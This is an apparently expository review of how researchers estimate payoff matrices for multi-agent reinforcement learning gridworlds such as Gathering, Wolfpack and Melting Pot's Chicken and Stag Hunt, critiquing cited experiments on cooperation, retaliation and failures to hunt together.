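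An agent with a small network may appear to cooperate in a gridworld only because it hasn't learned to aim at its rival. A payoff matrix cannot show this, because it records the payoff of each policy once learned, but not how hard the policy is to learn. Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a researcher who had only the two matrices would expect agents to behave alike in both games.

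The evidence for this explanation is limited, however, to two network sizes and two games, and the games also differ in their payoffs. In versions of Wolfpack that are Stag Hunts, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. A larger network that was better at finding best replies could therefore cooperate more in those versions and defect more in Gathering, even if both skills were equally hard. An experiment could separate the two explanations by widening the beam in Gathering, so that aiming is easy, and checking whether small networks then defect as much as large ones.

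### Which policies fill the cells

The formal definition classifies policies by their behaviour, but Leibo and colleagues classified them by the environment they had trained in. This mixes cooperativeness with skill. When the two kinds of policy meet in a version of Gathering with scarce apples, only the defectors have trained in similar conditions. Part of the gap between T and S may exist because the cooperators never learned to find scarce apples efficiently.

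Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training both kinds of policy in the same environment with different rewards. In their version of Gathering, apples grew back after 40 steps and a tagged player was out of the game for 20. Defectors learned from their own reward alone, while cooperators' reward also included half of their partner's. The agents used actor-critic learning instead of deep Q-networks. The estimated payoffs again formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the original finding does not depend on the old learning method or on cooperators training in an easier environment.

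Another difficulty is that a policy may work well only with the partner it trained with. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2017) trained several pairs of agents in the same game, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between pairs. In laser tag, where hitting the other player earns a point, the swap lowered a pair's combined reward by 34% on one map and 72% on a larger one. In a version of Gathering without tagging, it lowered the reward by only 0.3%, presumably because agents that only collect apples have little need to coordinate.

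We can't tell from either game how much this affects the matrices of Leibo and colleagues, whose Gathering has both apples and a beam. The risk seems greater in Wolfpack, because wolves can cooperate in two ways. One wolf may wait beside the prey while the other looks for its partner before hunting. Both count as cooperators, but they may spend much of the episode apart. If such pairs lower the average R, greed appears larger than it is, and a Stag Hunt could look like a Prisoner's Dilemma.

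The choice of cooperators can also change the game, even if the map, apples and beam stay the same and the estimates are accurate. The cooperators in Gathering did not fire back. Suppose the table instead contained agents that collect peacefully until someone tags them and then fight for the rest of the episode. With the invented numbers above, two of these agents still get 50 each, and two constant taggers still get 40 each. When one of these agents meets a constant tagger, they soon take turns tagging each other as two taggers would, so the aggressor might get 42 and the retaliator 38. Then R = 50, T = 42, P = 40 and S = 38, which is a Stag Hunt with a threshold p* of only 0.2.

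For the same reason, an equilibrium of the estimated matrix may not be an equilibrium of the gridworld. Mutual tagging is stable when the only alternative is a policy that never fires, but a third policy, such as one that mostly dodges, might do better against a tagger than either of those two.

### Replacing the two labels

Wang and colleagues also dealt with the problem that two labels are too few. They blended a cooperative policy with a defecting one:

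$$\pi^{w} = w\,\pi^C + (1-w)\,\pi^D.$$

At each step the blended agent draws its action from a weighted average of the two policies' probabilities, with the weighting set by w. Varying w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives eleven policies per player and 121 pairings. Raising one agent's w while its partner's stayed fixed lowered that agent's reward, but raising both together increased the total. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore held across the whole range of w, not just when comparing the two extremes.

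Wang and colleagues pointed out that the weight w only ranks agents by how cooperative they are. An agent with w = 0.6 is more cooperative than one with w = 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative. The blends also all lie on one line between two trained policies, so none of them is a retaliator.

A payoff table also becomes impractical with more players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, studied groups of five, for which a full table has 32 cells. They instead used a Schelling diagram, which plots the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector against the number of other cooperators. Five players need only ten points. With two players, the diagram's four points are R, S, T and P. In general, fear is the defector's advantage when few others cooperate, and greed is its advantage when many do. Their definition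 of a dilemma doesn't require 2R to exceed T + S, so the Harvest matrix above would count as one, even though taking turns yields more than mutual cooperation.

Hughes and colleagues produced cooperators and defectors by changing what each could do. In Harvest, cooperators could not pick apples where few remained. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone clears waste from the water supply, defectors could not clean. This makes the labels unambiguous, but it also means the experimenter has partly fixed the agents' behaviour.

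In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2025) judge cooperation by a group's total reward instead of labelling individual policies. They count a group as fully cooperative if it earns as much as agents trained to maximise that total. They then measure how much of its own reward each agent can keep, sharing out the rest, before the group falls below that standard. The standard will be too low if the agents trained on the group reward learn poorly. To reduce this risk, they first trained one agent alone and added the others gradually.

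Their measure quantifies how strong a dilemma is, but it doesn't separate greed from fear. To tell whether a gridworld resembles Chicken or Stag Hunt, a researcher still needs the four payoffs. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) estimates them with the original method for a Stag Hunt on a small grid.

### Gathering with programs instead of networks

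*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) revisits Gathering with policies that language models wrote as code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program, ten agents ran it, and the model then revised it three times based on the results. Apples grew back after 25 steps, and an agent hit twice was removed for 25 steps. The instructions were always to maximise reward per agent.

Models that received only the average reward as feedback wrote elaborate combat systems. Models that also received measures of equality, how long resources lasted and how many agents stayed in play wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never fired. With Gemini, the ten agents together collected 4.58 apples per step when the feedback was reward alone and 4.59 when it included the other measures. A simple program that walked to the nearest apple collected 1.29, and a tabular Q-learner collected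 0.77.

For a model that can write either program, aiming is not much harder than collecting, so Leibo and colleagues' explanation gives no reason to expect it to be peaceful by default. The combat code is consistent with this. But we can learn little from the experiment about whether self-interested agents would stay peaceful. All ten agents ran the same program and the model was given only their average reward, so an attack that gained one agent apples at another's expense did not improve the score. Gallego in effect compared R with P. Estimating S and T would require putting an agent that runs the combat program on a map with agents that keep to their territories.

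## Gathering resources as the choice of strategy: Melting Pot

In Gathering and Wolfpack, the payoff matrix researchers estimated depended on which agents they labelled cooperative. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games from DeepMind, contains gridworlds that avoid this problem because the payoff matrix is part of their rules. In "Chicken in the matrix" and "Stag Hunt in the matrix", agents walk around a map and pick up coloured resources. Green stands for dove or stag, and red for hawk or hare. Each agent can also fire a beam. When the beam hits another agent, both receive a payoff that depends on what each is carrying.

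### From inventory to payoff

Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, give the rules of the suite's second version. Every player starts with one item of each colour. A player who holds $\rho_i$ items of type *i* plays the matching strategy with weight

$$v_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j},$$

and its reward for a meeting is

$$r = v^{\top} A\, v',$$

where A is the payoff matrix and v′ holds the partner's weights. The proportions of the inventory thus act as a mixed strategy. The game makes no random draw, however, and simply pays the average that the two mixed strategies would earn.

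The Chicken matrix has R = 3, S = 2, T = 5 and P = 0. Suppose one player has picked up five red items and so carries 1 dove and 6 hawk, while its partner has picked up five green ones and carries 6 dove and 1 hawk. The first player's weights are 1/7 for dove and 6/7 for hawk, and it gets

$$\frac{(1\cdot 6)\,3 + (1\cdot 1)\,2 + (6\cdot 6)\,5 + (6\cdot 1)\,0}{49} = \frac{200}{49} \approx 4.08.$$

| Player carries | Partner carries | Player gets | Partner gets |
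|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dove, 1 hawk | 6 dove, 1 hawk | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 1 dove, 6 hawk | 6 dove, 1 hawk | 4.08 | 1.94 |
| 1 dove, 6 hawk | 1 dove, 6 hawk | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Two hawks get 0 each in the matrix but 0.92 each on the map, because each still carries the dove item it started with. These inventories are realistic, since the hawk and dove programs that Agapiou and colleagues use as test partners in the two-player game aim to collect at least five or seven items before meeting the other player.

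In Stag Hunt, R = 4, S = 0, and a hare is worth 2 whatever the partner does, so T = P = 2. The threshold p* is 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

Players start with one item of each colour, which is equivalent to choosing each action half the time. In this Chicken matrix, that is the equilibrium in which both players choose at random, and in Stag Hunt it is p*. Against a partner who has collected nothing, a player therefore gets 2.5 in Chicken and 2 in Stag Hunt, whatever it carries. Once the partner picks up its first item, the better choice is the other colour in Chicken and the same colour in Stag Hunt.

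### When taking turns pays

The Chicken matrix fails one of the four conditions for a social dilemma, that 2R be greater than T + S, because 2R is 6 and T + S is 7. Two players who take turns playing hawk average 3.5 each, more than the 3 each that two doves get.

On the map, this holds only for players who gather a lot. Suppose each player collects items of only one colour before each meeting, and both always collect the same number. If they take turns, one collects red while the other collects green, and they swap colours after each meeting.

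| Items each player collects | Average if they take turns | Average if both collect dove |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 3.01 | 3.06 |
| 6 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 7 | 3.10 | 3.06 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 3.04 |

If players have fewer than six items each, two doves do better than players who take turns, so the game meets the condition. It no longer meets the condition if they have more than six. Test partners that collect five items are therefore on the opposite side of this threshold from those that collect seven, although the difference at those counts is only a few hundredths of a point per meeting.

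### What the map adds

An agent's score is its total reward over an episode, so it depends on both how often the agent meets others and how much reward it gets from each meeting. After a meeting, both players leave the map and return with fresh inventories. They are away for 5 steps in the two-player form of the game, which Agapiou and colleagues call "Repeated", and 50 steps in the eight-player form, called "Arena".

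Whether careful cooperation is worth the time can depend on the length of this wait. Suppose an item takes four steps to collect, and two players meet as soon as both have enough.

| Pair in Stag Hunt | Reward per meeting | Per 100 steps, two-player form | Per 100 steps, eight-player form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both collect six stag items | 3.31 | 11 | 4.5 |
| Both collect one stag item | 2.44 | 27 | 4.5 |
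| Both collect one hare item | 1.78 | 20 | 3.3 |

In the two-player form, two hasty hare hunters earn almost twice as much per step as two careful stag hunters. In the eight-player form the careful stag hunters do better, because the wait is so long that four extra steps of gathering matter less. The figure of four extra steps is invented, but both waits are real. A low reward per meeting may therefore result from agents hurrying for good reason.

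Resources can also run out. In Stag Hunt, hunters who pick up more stag items than they need may leave none for others, who then can't cooperate even if they want to. Agapiou and colleagues describe the same problem in their Prisoner's Dilemma, where a crowd of cooperators often exhausts the green items. A newcomer can infer from the shortage that the others are cooperating, but the shortage also makes it hard to join them.

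Agents can't see each other's inventories, but they can sometimes watch what a partner picks up, because they see nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side. In Chicken, an agent that sees its partner collect red still has time to collect green. Collecting red early and in the partner's view therefore gives an agent some of the advantage of a driver who has committed to not swerving.

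With eight players, agents also choose whom to meet, though an agent can force a meeting by firing at another. In Chicken, a hawk gains by looking for doves, because it gets 5 from a dove and nothing from another hawk. In Stag Hunt, hare hunters have no such reason to pursue stag hunters, because a hare is worth 2 whoever they meet. A stag hunter who can recognise other stag hunters can do well even where they are a minority.

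### The first version

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first version of the suite, with eight players in both games. That version used the same matrices, but the rules around them were different.

| | First version | Version 2.0, two players | Version 2.0, eight players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting inventory | Empty | One of each | One of each |
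| Who leaves after a meeting | The player who earned less | Both | Both |
| Steps away | 200 | 5 | 50 |
| Length of an episode | 1,000 steps | At least 1,000, then a random end | At least 1,000, then a random end |

When players started with an empty inventory, collecting one red item made a player a pure hawk. In version 2.0, the same item makes a player's strategy only two-thirds hawk, so committing to a strategy takes time and can be partial.

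The old rule on who leaves matters even more, because it added a reward for winning. If two players earned the same, the one who had fired stayed and the other left. A dove that met a hawk got 2 but also lost 200 steps, a fifth of the episode. Let w be the value of those steps. If two hawks are equally likely to fire first, each expects −w/2 from a clash, while a dove facing a hawk gets 2 − w. Fighting back is then better than yielding when w exceeds 4, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The selfish agents of Leibo and colleagues earned 12 to 16 points in 1,000 steps, or about 3 per 200 steps. On this rough estimate, w was slightly below 4, so the game was still Chicken. Version 2.0 removes both players for the same time, so winning brings no extra reward.

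Leibo and colleagues noted that in the old fixed-length episodes, an agent facing partners who retaliate would probably do best to play dove until near the end, then switch to hawk when no time remained for revenge. In version 2.0, once an episode has passed 1,000 steps, it ends with a probability of 0.1 after every further 100 steps, so an agent can't tell which meeting will be the last.

### Partners the agents have not met

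Melting Pot tests agents on a map they know, with a background population of pre-trained partners they did not meet in training. The tested agents do not train during the test, though they can still react to what they see. Their score is their own average reward, excluding the background population's rewards.

The designers trained most of these partners with artificial rewards, such as a reward for collecting mainly red resources. For more complicated behaviour, such as retaliation, they trained a network to pursue several goals and wrote a short program that switches between them. The two-player games include the following partners.

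| Partner | What earns most in Chicken | What earns most in Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Hawk | Stag |
| Always defects | Dove | Hare |
| Cooperates until the agent defects once, then always defects ("grim") | Dove | Stag |
| Copies the agent's last choice ("tit-for-tat") | Alternate hawk and dove | Stag |
| Defects, but switches to tit-for-tat if punished | Hawk first, then alternate | Hare first, then stag |

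A high score in the top row means that the agent exploits its partner in Chicken and cooperates in Stag Hunt. A high score in the second row means that in Chicken the agent yields to a hawk, and in Stag Hunt it gives up on a partner who will never help. Both are best replies to the partner, but neither is cooperation in the sense of reaching the best joint outcome.

The grim partner gives an agent a reason to keep playing dove. Under the payoff matrix, playing hawk once gains the agent 2. From then on the partner always plays hawk, and the agent gets at most 2 per meeting instead of 3. Playing hawk therefore raises the agent's total only if fewer than two meetings follow. Agapiou and colleagues report that trained pairs usually have more than 50 meetings in an episode. A high score against this partner shows sustained cooperation, though an agent that plays dove against everyone would also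 score high.

The two games differ most when the partner plays tit-for-tat. In Stag Hunt, the agent can do no better than steady cooperation, which earns 4 per meeting. In Chicken, an agent that plays hawk once gets 5, and its partner copies the move at the next meeting. If the agent plays dove at that meeting, it gets 2, and the partner then returns to dove. This cycle averages 3.5 per meeting, so Agapiou and colleagues recommend it. Both players gain equally, so a high score shows coordination even though the agent plays hawk half the time. By the calculation above, the cycle beats steady dove only if both players collect more than six items.

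The last partner in the table has to learn that defecting leaves it worse off. In Chicken, an agent punishes it by playing hawk against hawk and getting 0 instead of 2. If one punishment is enough, taking turns afterwards earns the agent 1.5 more per meeting than giving way would, so it recovers its loss after two meetings. In Stag Hunt, "punish" is a poor description, because a hare hunter gets 2 whatever its partner does, and answering hare with hare does it no harm. The partner changes its behaviour only because the designers programmed it to.

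The eight-player games can also mix partners with different strategies. In one Chicken scenario, three tested agents join five partners, some of whom always play hawk while the others always play dove. The agents do best if they identify each partner's strategy, then play hawk against the doves and dove against the hawks. In another scenario, each of the seven partners tolerates one hawk move. An agent can get 5 from each partner once, but must then keep playing dove.

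### Scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners

Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms on each game in the first version of Melting Pot. A3C is a standard actor-critic method, V-MPO is a newer general-purpose method, and OPRE was designed for games with several agents. They also trained a prosocial version of each, in which agents learned from the group's average reward instead of their own. Eight agents trained together for a billion steps each. The table gives average rewards per episode for two of the algorithms. An "exploiter" is an A3C agent that trained directly with the test partners, and its reward serves as a rough upper limit.

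| Game and partners | A3C | Prosocial A3C | OPRE | Prosocial OPRE | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, training partners | 15.6 | 23.8 | 14.8 | 24.7 | – |
| Chicken, one agent among seven doves | 70.2 | 26.4 | 72.4 | 21.2 | 98.9 |
| Chicken, five agents with three hawks | 11.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| Chicken, two agents among six grim partners | 30.1 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 15.6 | 36.4 |
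| Stag Hunt, training partners | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 | – |
| Stag Hunt, one agent among seven stag hunters | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 | 65.9 |
| Stag Hunt, one agent among seven hare hunters | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 54.4 |
| Stag Hunt, two agents among six grim partners | 39.3 | 24.0 | 40.4 | 27.7 | 53.8 |

In Chicken, prosocial agents earned at least 50% more than selfish ones with their training partners. Among seven doves, the selfish agents earned about three times as much. A single meeting pays at most 5, so an agent that scores 70 must have had at least 14 meetings in the episode. To reach the highest scores in the table, an agent has to be good at finding doves and playing hawk against them.

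Leibo and colleagues also measured what the partners in the background population earned, which the main score leaves out. This helps distinguish the two kinds of success. In Chicken, prosocial visitors greatly increased the partners' earnings but also slightly increased inequality, probably because not every partner found a prosocial visitor to exploit.

Selfish agents also earned much more than prosocial ones among grim partners, although the recommended strategy was to play dove for most of the episode. This may be because a partner that lost to a hawk left the map for 200 steps before it could retaliate, and an agent could meanwhile exploit others that had not yet met a hawk. If so, the 30 points reflect retaliation that came too slowly to protect the doves. The threat of retaliation should be stronger in the two-player form of version 2.0, where the victim returns after 5 steps and has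 only one possible target.

Another test in Chicken used partners that look for players collecting dove and then play hawk against them. Leibo and colleagues suggested that a visitor could defeat these partners by appearing to collect dove and then playing hawk. Under the payoff matrix, that trick would score 0 because both players would play hawk, while playing dove would score 2. The trick could help only through the old rule that the player who fires stays on the map.

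In Stag Hunt, prosocial OPRE agents had by far the best score in training, 41.6, but earned only 2.4 among hare hunters, where an agent that acted at random got 1.3. The prosocial agents had learned to hunt stag with willing partners and did not adjust when there were none. Leibo and colleagues explained that prosocial agents learn only cooperative strategies in training, so defectors can exploit them.

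That explanation does not cover the test with seven stag hunters, who never defect, where prosocial OPRE agents earned less than half as much as selfish ones. The old removal rule may again be responsible. When two stag hunters met, the one who fired stayed and the other left for 200 steps. An agent that learns from the group's reward has little reason to care which one stays, so it may let others fire first. A visitor that does this spends much of the episode off the map, and the score counts only the visitor's own reward.

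Even in Stag Hunt, a good score among stag hunters does not prove that an agent hunted stag. A3C could have earned its 34 points from about nine meetings at 4 points each by playing stag, or from about seventeen at 2 points each by playing hare. The exploiter, an agent trained for that test, scored higher. Leibo and colleagues rescale scores so that the worst agent in a test (usually the random agent) gets 0 and the best (usually the exploiter) gets 1. On this scale, A3C got about 0.5 with stag hunters and about the same with hare hunters.

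Leibo and colleagues also let each agent play with seven copies of itself. Eight copies of a selfish A3C agent earned 14.8 on average in Chicken, almost as much as the eight different agents that had trained together. If some of those agents had become fixed hawks and others fixed doves, the copies of a hawk would have clashed constantly and the average would have been much lower. So the eight agents did not split into fixed versions of the roles that theory predicts for two separate learners. These agents have memory and see different parts of the map, so copies of one policy can still act differently at the same time.

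All these figures come from one training run per algorithm and game, so small differences mean little. But the gaps between selfish and prosocial agents are large among doves and hare hunters, and they also appear with V-MPO. Selfish V-MPO agents earned 76.7 among doves and 20.8 among hare hunters, while prosocial ones earned 33.7 and 3.7.

For version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues trained an improved actor-critic method along with V-MPO and OPRE, with three runs per game. In two-player Chicken and Stag Hunt, they trained five agents together and drew two for each episode, so that no agent could get used to a single partner. Prosocial agents again did worse than selfish ones on average across the suite, but this time they did best in Stag Hunt. The starting inventory, the removal rule, the test partners and the algorithms had all changed, so the two sets of results can't show which change mattered.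 Ending the prize for winning a meeting would probably help prosocial agents. Agapiou and colleagues don't include Chicken in their examples of prosocial success, and several of the test partners in that game reward an agent for playing hawk.

### Training with a memory of old policies

If agents fail with strangers because they have practised only with each other, training them with more varied partners should help. In *RPM*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) used earlier versions of the agents as these partners, a method they called ranked policy memory.

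1. During training, it saves copies of the agents' policies, sorted into ranks by how much reward they earned in an episode.
2. At the start of an episode, with probability one half, it replaces every agent's policy with a saved one. It first picks a rank at random for each agent and then a policy from that rank.
3. The current policies learn from the resulting play.

The ranks keep the sample balanced. After training on Stag Hunt, the memory held more than 600 policies with very low rewards, most of them from early training, when agents were still exploring. A plain random draw would often pick these weak policies. Qiu and colleagues got better results with ranks than with a random draw in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coordination game, but very wide ranks cut the Prisoner's Dilemma score from 10.6 to 4.2.

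A policy's rank depends only on its reward, which reflects both skill and cooperativeness. In Stag Hunt, a policy may rank low because it can hardly find resources or because it competently hunts hare. Training with the second kind seems to be better preparation for partners that hunt hare. Qiu and colleagues suggested that future work sort policies by other features of their behaviour.

They tested the method in six games from the first version of Melting Pot, with one set of test partners for each. On average it scored about 402% higher than MAPPO, the algorithm they built it on. In Chicken, a visitor joined seven doves. The new method clearly beat the next best one, which also trained with old policies but without ranks, and earned a little over 20. In Stag Hunt, a visitor joined seven stag hunters and earned about 14.

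The large average gain partly reflects a weak starting point. In the same Stag Hunt test, Leibo and colleagues' ordinary selfish A3C agents had earned 34. Those agents had trained for a billion steps, while Qiu and colleagues stopped at 200 million frames, so their lower score is not evidence against using a policy memory. The comparison does show that longer training can matter as much as more varied partners.

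The two tests also reward opposite behaviour. A higher score among doves means the visitor exploits them better, while a higher score among stag hunters probably means it joins them more often. Qiu and colleagues motivated their method with a different case, in which an agent trained to hunt stag meets a partner who only hunts hare. Neither test includes that partner, so an agent that always hunted stag would have done well in the Stag Hunt test without adapting to anyone.

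*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents relying on a fixed library of old policies adjust poorly when partners often change their strategies. Its agent keeps records of how teammates and opponents have behaved, and retrieves those that resemble the current situation. A second network uses the retrieved records to set the parameters of the agent's policy. The method outperformed earlier ones in Melting Pot and in two cooperative games. In Chicken, an agent that better predicts its partners' behavior should yield to hawks sooner, but should also exploit doves sooner.

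### What a contest rewarded

A contest based on Melting Pot showed that a high score can be a poor sign of cooperation. Twenty-three teams entered, and the organisers tested the final entries in 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, then estimated how strong each entry was in each social ability, such as following a convention, by relating its results to the abilities each scenario required.

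The top entries were more likely than others to score high in scenarios that required none of these abilities, and some lower-scoring entries were better at particular kinds of cooperation. The contest's organisers reported that the winning team had used a hard-coded policy tailored to specific games. Tešić and colleagues concluded that some teams may have concentrated on scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage.

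Their results cover the whole contest, but the Chicken scores from the first version of Melting Pot show how an average can hide the same thing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the selfish A3C agent gets 0.70 among seven doves and its prosocial version gets 0.24. The selfish agent does well in this test by exploiting its partners, which raises its average over all Chicken scenarios. Tešić and colleagues recommended describing more precisely which abilities each scenario requires. For Chicken, the descriptions would have to distinguish partners that reward exploitation from those that reward yielding, restraint or taking turns.

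## When gridworld agents fail to hunt together

In Melting Pot, an agent can choose stag on its own by picking up green items. In other gridworlds, the hunt itself is a joint task because both agents have to reach a moving stag at the same time. Agents there may settle for a smaller reward that each can get alone, for two possible reasons. They may have learned how to catch the stag but avoid hunting because the partner might not come, which is the risk in the matrix game. Or they may have caught it together too rarely to learn that hunting brings a larger reward.

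### Eight versions of one hunt

Yasir and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a 5×5 grid with one stag and two plants, which take the place of hares. Two agents on the stag's square together get 25 each, while an agent there alone loses 1. An agent that reaches a plant gets 2, whatever its partner does. After its first reward or penalty, an agent freezes until its partner has received one too, and then the episode ends. An agent that reaches the stag's square early can't wait there for its partner, so both have to be there on the same step.

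The grid comes in eight versions. The agents start either in the two top corners or in random positions, and the stag starts either in the centre or in a random position. The stag then either approaches the nearest agent or wanders at random. In each version, Yasir and colleagues trained five pairs of independent learners for four million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how much a single update changes the policy.

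| Agents start | Stag starts | Stag approaches the nearest agent | Stag wanders at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corners | In the centre | Hunting and foraging | Foraging |
| At random | In the centre | Hunting and foraging | Foraging |
| In the corners | At random | Hunting and foraging | Hunting and foraging |
| At random | At random | Hunting and foraging | Foraging |

Yasir and colleagues inferred these outcomes from each pair's total reward, which is 50 for a joint catch and 4 when both agents forage. In the three versions marked "Foraging", the total rarely rose above 4. In the other five, it stayed between 4 and 50. Some of the shortfall from 50 may come from failed hunts rather than foraging.

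They concluded that agents hunt less as the environment becomes more complex, meaning more random. The table only loosely supports this. When the stag wandered and the agents started in the corners, randomising the stag's starting place too increased hunting.

The stag's movement seems to matter more than the number of random elements in the game. A stag that approaches the nearest agent is easier to catch, because two agents can wait on the same square for it to reach them. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) saw agents do this in a similar game. An approaching stag also makes foraging less safe, since it may catch an agent heading for a plant.

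Yasir and colleagues then searched for better training settings for the three failing versions, running five trials for each. They trained with the best settings for twelve times as long, but the agents still foraged.

A two-stage curriculum, in which agents train on an altered task before the real one, did work. For the first half of training, plants were worth nothing and every step carried a penalty of 0.5. The original rewards returned for the second half. Pairs then earned far more than foraging yields, although they trained no longer than in the first experiment. So agents with this learning method could hunt in all three versions, at least part of the time.

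### Which outcome is risk-dominant?

Yasir and colleagues describe the foraging agents as having reached the risk-dominant equilibrium. By Harsanyi and Selten's test, they had not. Against a partner that chooses each action half the time, hunting yields (25 − 1)/2 = 12 and foraging yields 2. The threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{2-(-1)}{(25-2)+(2-(-1))} = \frac{3}{26} \approx 0.12,$$

so a hunter needs only a 12% chance that its partner will join it. Hunting is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

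This calculation assumes that two willing hunters always catch the stag, and on the grid they often miss. Yasir and colleagues also estimated payoff matrices from play, pairing the hunters from the curriculum with the agents that had learned to forage. They averaged each cell over 5,000 episodes. This is the matrix for the version in which everything is random:

| | Hunter | Forager |
|---|---|---|
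| Hunter | 8.38, 8.37 | 0.42, 1.87 |
| Forager | 1.96, 0.33 | 1.95, 1.87 |

Two hunters had an average payoff of 8.38, so they caught the stag together in only 28% to 36% of episodes, since an agent gets 2 or −1 in the remaining episodes. Even so, hunting is risk-dominant in all three failing versions. In this one, the row player does better by hunting if its partner hunts with a probability above 1.53/(6.42 + 1.53), or about 0.19. In the other two, where hunters were more successful, this threshold is between 0.10 and 0.14.

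The matrix supports the claim that mutual foraging is an equilibrium, because a forager's payoff drops from 1.95 to 0.42 if it switches to the hunter's policy while its partner keeps foraging. But that doesn't explain why the agents ended up in this equilibrium when a better one existed.

Simple learners in the bare matrix would rarely end up not hunting. Tang and colleagues analyse learners that adjust their probability of hunting in proportion to the slope of their expected payoff. Two such learners end up hunting unless their starting probabilities add up to less than 2p*. If they start at random, about 97% of pairs learn to hunt under the specified rewards, and about 93% under the estimated matrix above. Something about the grid must account for the difference.

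### Doubt or difficulty

The best evidence against doubt about a partner as the cause of these failures comes from a comparison by Yasir and colleagues. They trained a single PPO policy to control both agents and maximise their total reward. This controller had no partner to doubt, yet it failed in the same three versions. Even in the version with no randomness, some runs ended with very different strategies.

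A rough estimate shows why hunting is hard to discover. Suppose an untrained partner is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares. An agent that steps onto the stag's square then finds its partner there 4% of the time, so its average reward is 0.04 × 25 − 0.96 × 1 = 0.04, compared with 2 for a plant. At this stage, hunts fail because the partner hasn't learned to be in the right place at the right time, not because it has learned to avoid hunting. As both agents learn to walk straight to the plants, episodes become shorter and chance meetings at the stag become even rarer.

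Yasir and colleagues could reply that this is a risk like any other, because if the partner is at the stag only 4% of the time, avoiding the stag is the best reply whether the partner prefers plants or can't find its way. They could add that a single controller may face the same problem. If it draws the two agents' moves separately, random moves by one agent make it look unwise for the other to approach the stag. Their search for better settings also included a bonus for acting more randomly, which should help agents explore.

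The last point is weak, because a partner that acts more randomly is also less likely to arrive on time. The rest of the reply is reasonable, but it changes what "risk" means. Risk dominance depends only on the payoffs, which favour hunting. The 4% depends on the size of the map, the stag's movements and the agents' lack of skill, so difficulty of discovery explains the result better than strategic risk does.

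The curriculum can't settle the question, because making plants worthless both lowers p* from 3/26 to 1/26 and removes the reward that drew agents away before they had learned to catch the stag.

A better experiment would keep the map and the plants the same but change the reward for reaching the stag alone from −1 to 2, the same as for reaching a plant. This would remove the risk of hunting without making it easier to arrive together. If pairs still foraged, the difficulty of arriving together would explain why. If they hunted, the penalty must have kept them away, and the single controller should then be tested with the same rewards. If it also began to hunt, the penalty had been discouraging exploration, and doubt about a partner was not needed to explain the failure.

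### Changing the penalty or the distance

*AllenAct* (2020), which introduces software for training agents, contains something close to the first half of that experiment. It uses another 5×5 stag hunt and varies only the penalty for hunting alone. Over five runs at each penalty, agents learned to hunt together when the penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2, and to collect plants when it was 3.

So the penalty can decide the outcome when the map stays the same. The stag in this game covers four squares, which should make joint catches easier to discover and may be why agents tolerated a penalty of 2. But a larger penalty both raises p* and increases the loss from every accidental encounter with the stag during exploration. The experiment can't separate these two effects because it has no single controller for comparison.

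How far agents start from the stag also affects whether they learn to hunt together. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested the hypothesis that joint hunting is easier to learn near the stag by starting PPO agents near either the stag or the hares. Ordinary agents that started near the hares learned to catch hares very early in training and never learned to cooperate. Agents whose rewards included an added social preference learned to cooperate from both starting places.

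When the joint task is easy, attitudes to risk can decide the outcome. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses a 9×9 game modelled on Melting Pot, in which agents pick up a stag or a hare and then interact when adjacent. Each agent observes its distance to the nearest stag and the nearest hare, and what both players carry. Agents with little risk aversion learned to choose stag, and highly risk-averse agents learned to choose hare. Moving the game onto a grid therefore does not by itself lead agents to choose hare.

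### Foraging tasks with no hare

Agents can fail to cooperate even when they share every reward and have no smaller reward, like the hare, to pursue alone. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a level-based foraging task, in which agents collect food that one agent may be unable to collect alone. In the two-agent version, both must try to collect the food on the same step. Each agent receives 1 if they succeed and loses 0.6 if an attempt fails. Seven established algorithms earned little or nothing.

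The payoffs for two agents standing beside the food are R = 1, S = T = −0.6 and P = 0, so trying to collect it is the better choice only if the partner tries more than about 27% of the time (p* ≈ 0.27). Trying is therefore risk-dominant, and learners that began by trying half the time would succeed. But an untrained agent chooses among five actions, four moves and an attempt to collect, so it tries only 20% of the time. Against such a partner, trying yields 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.28 on average and not trying yields −0.12, so both agents learn to stop trying.

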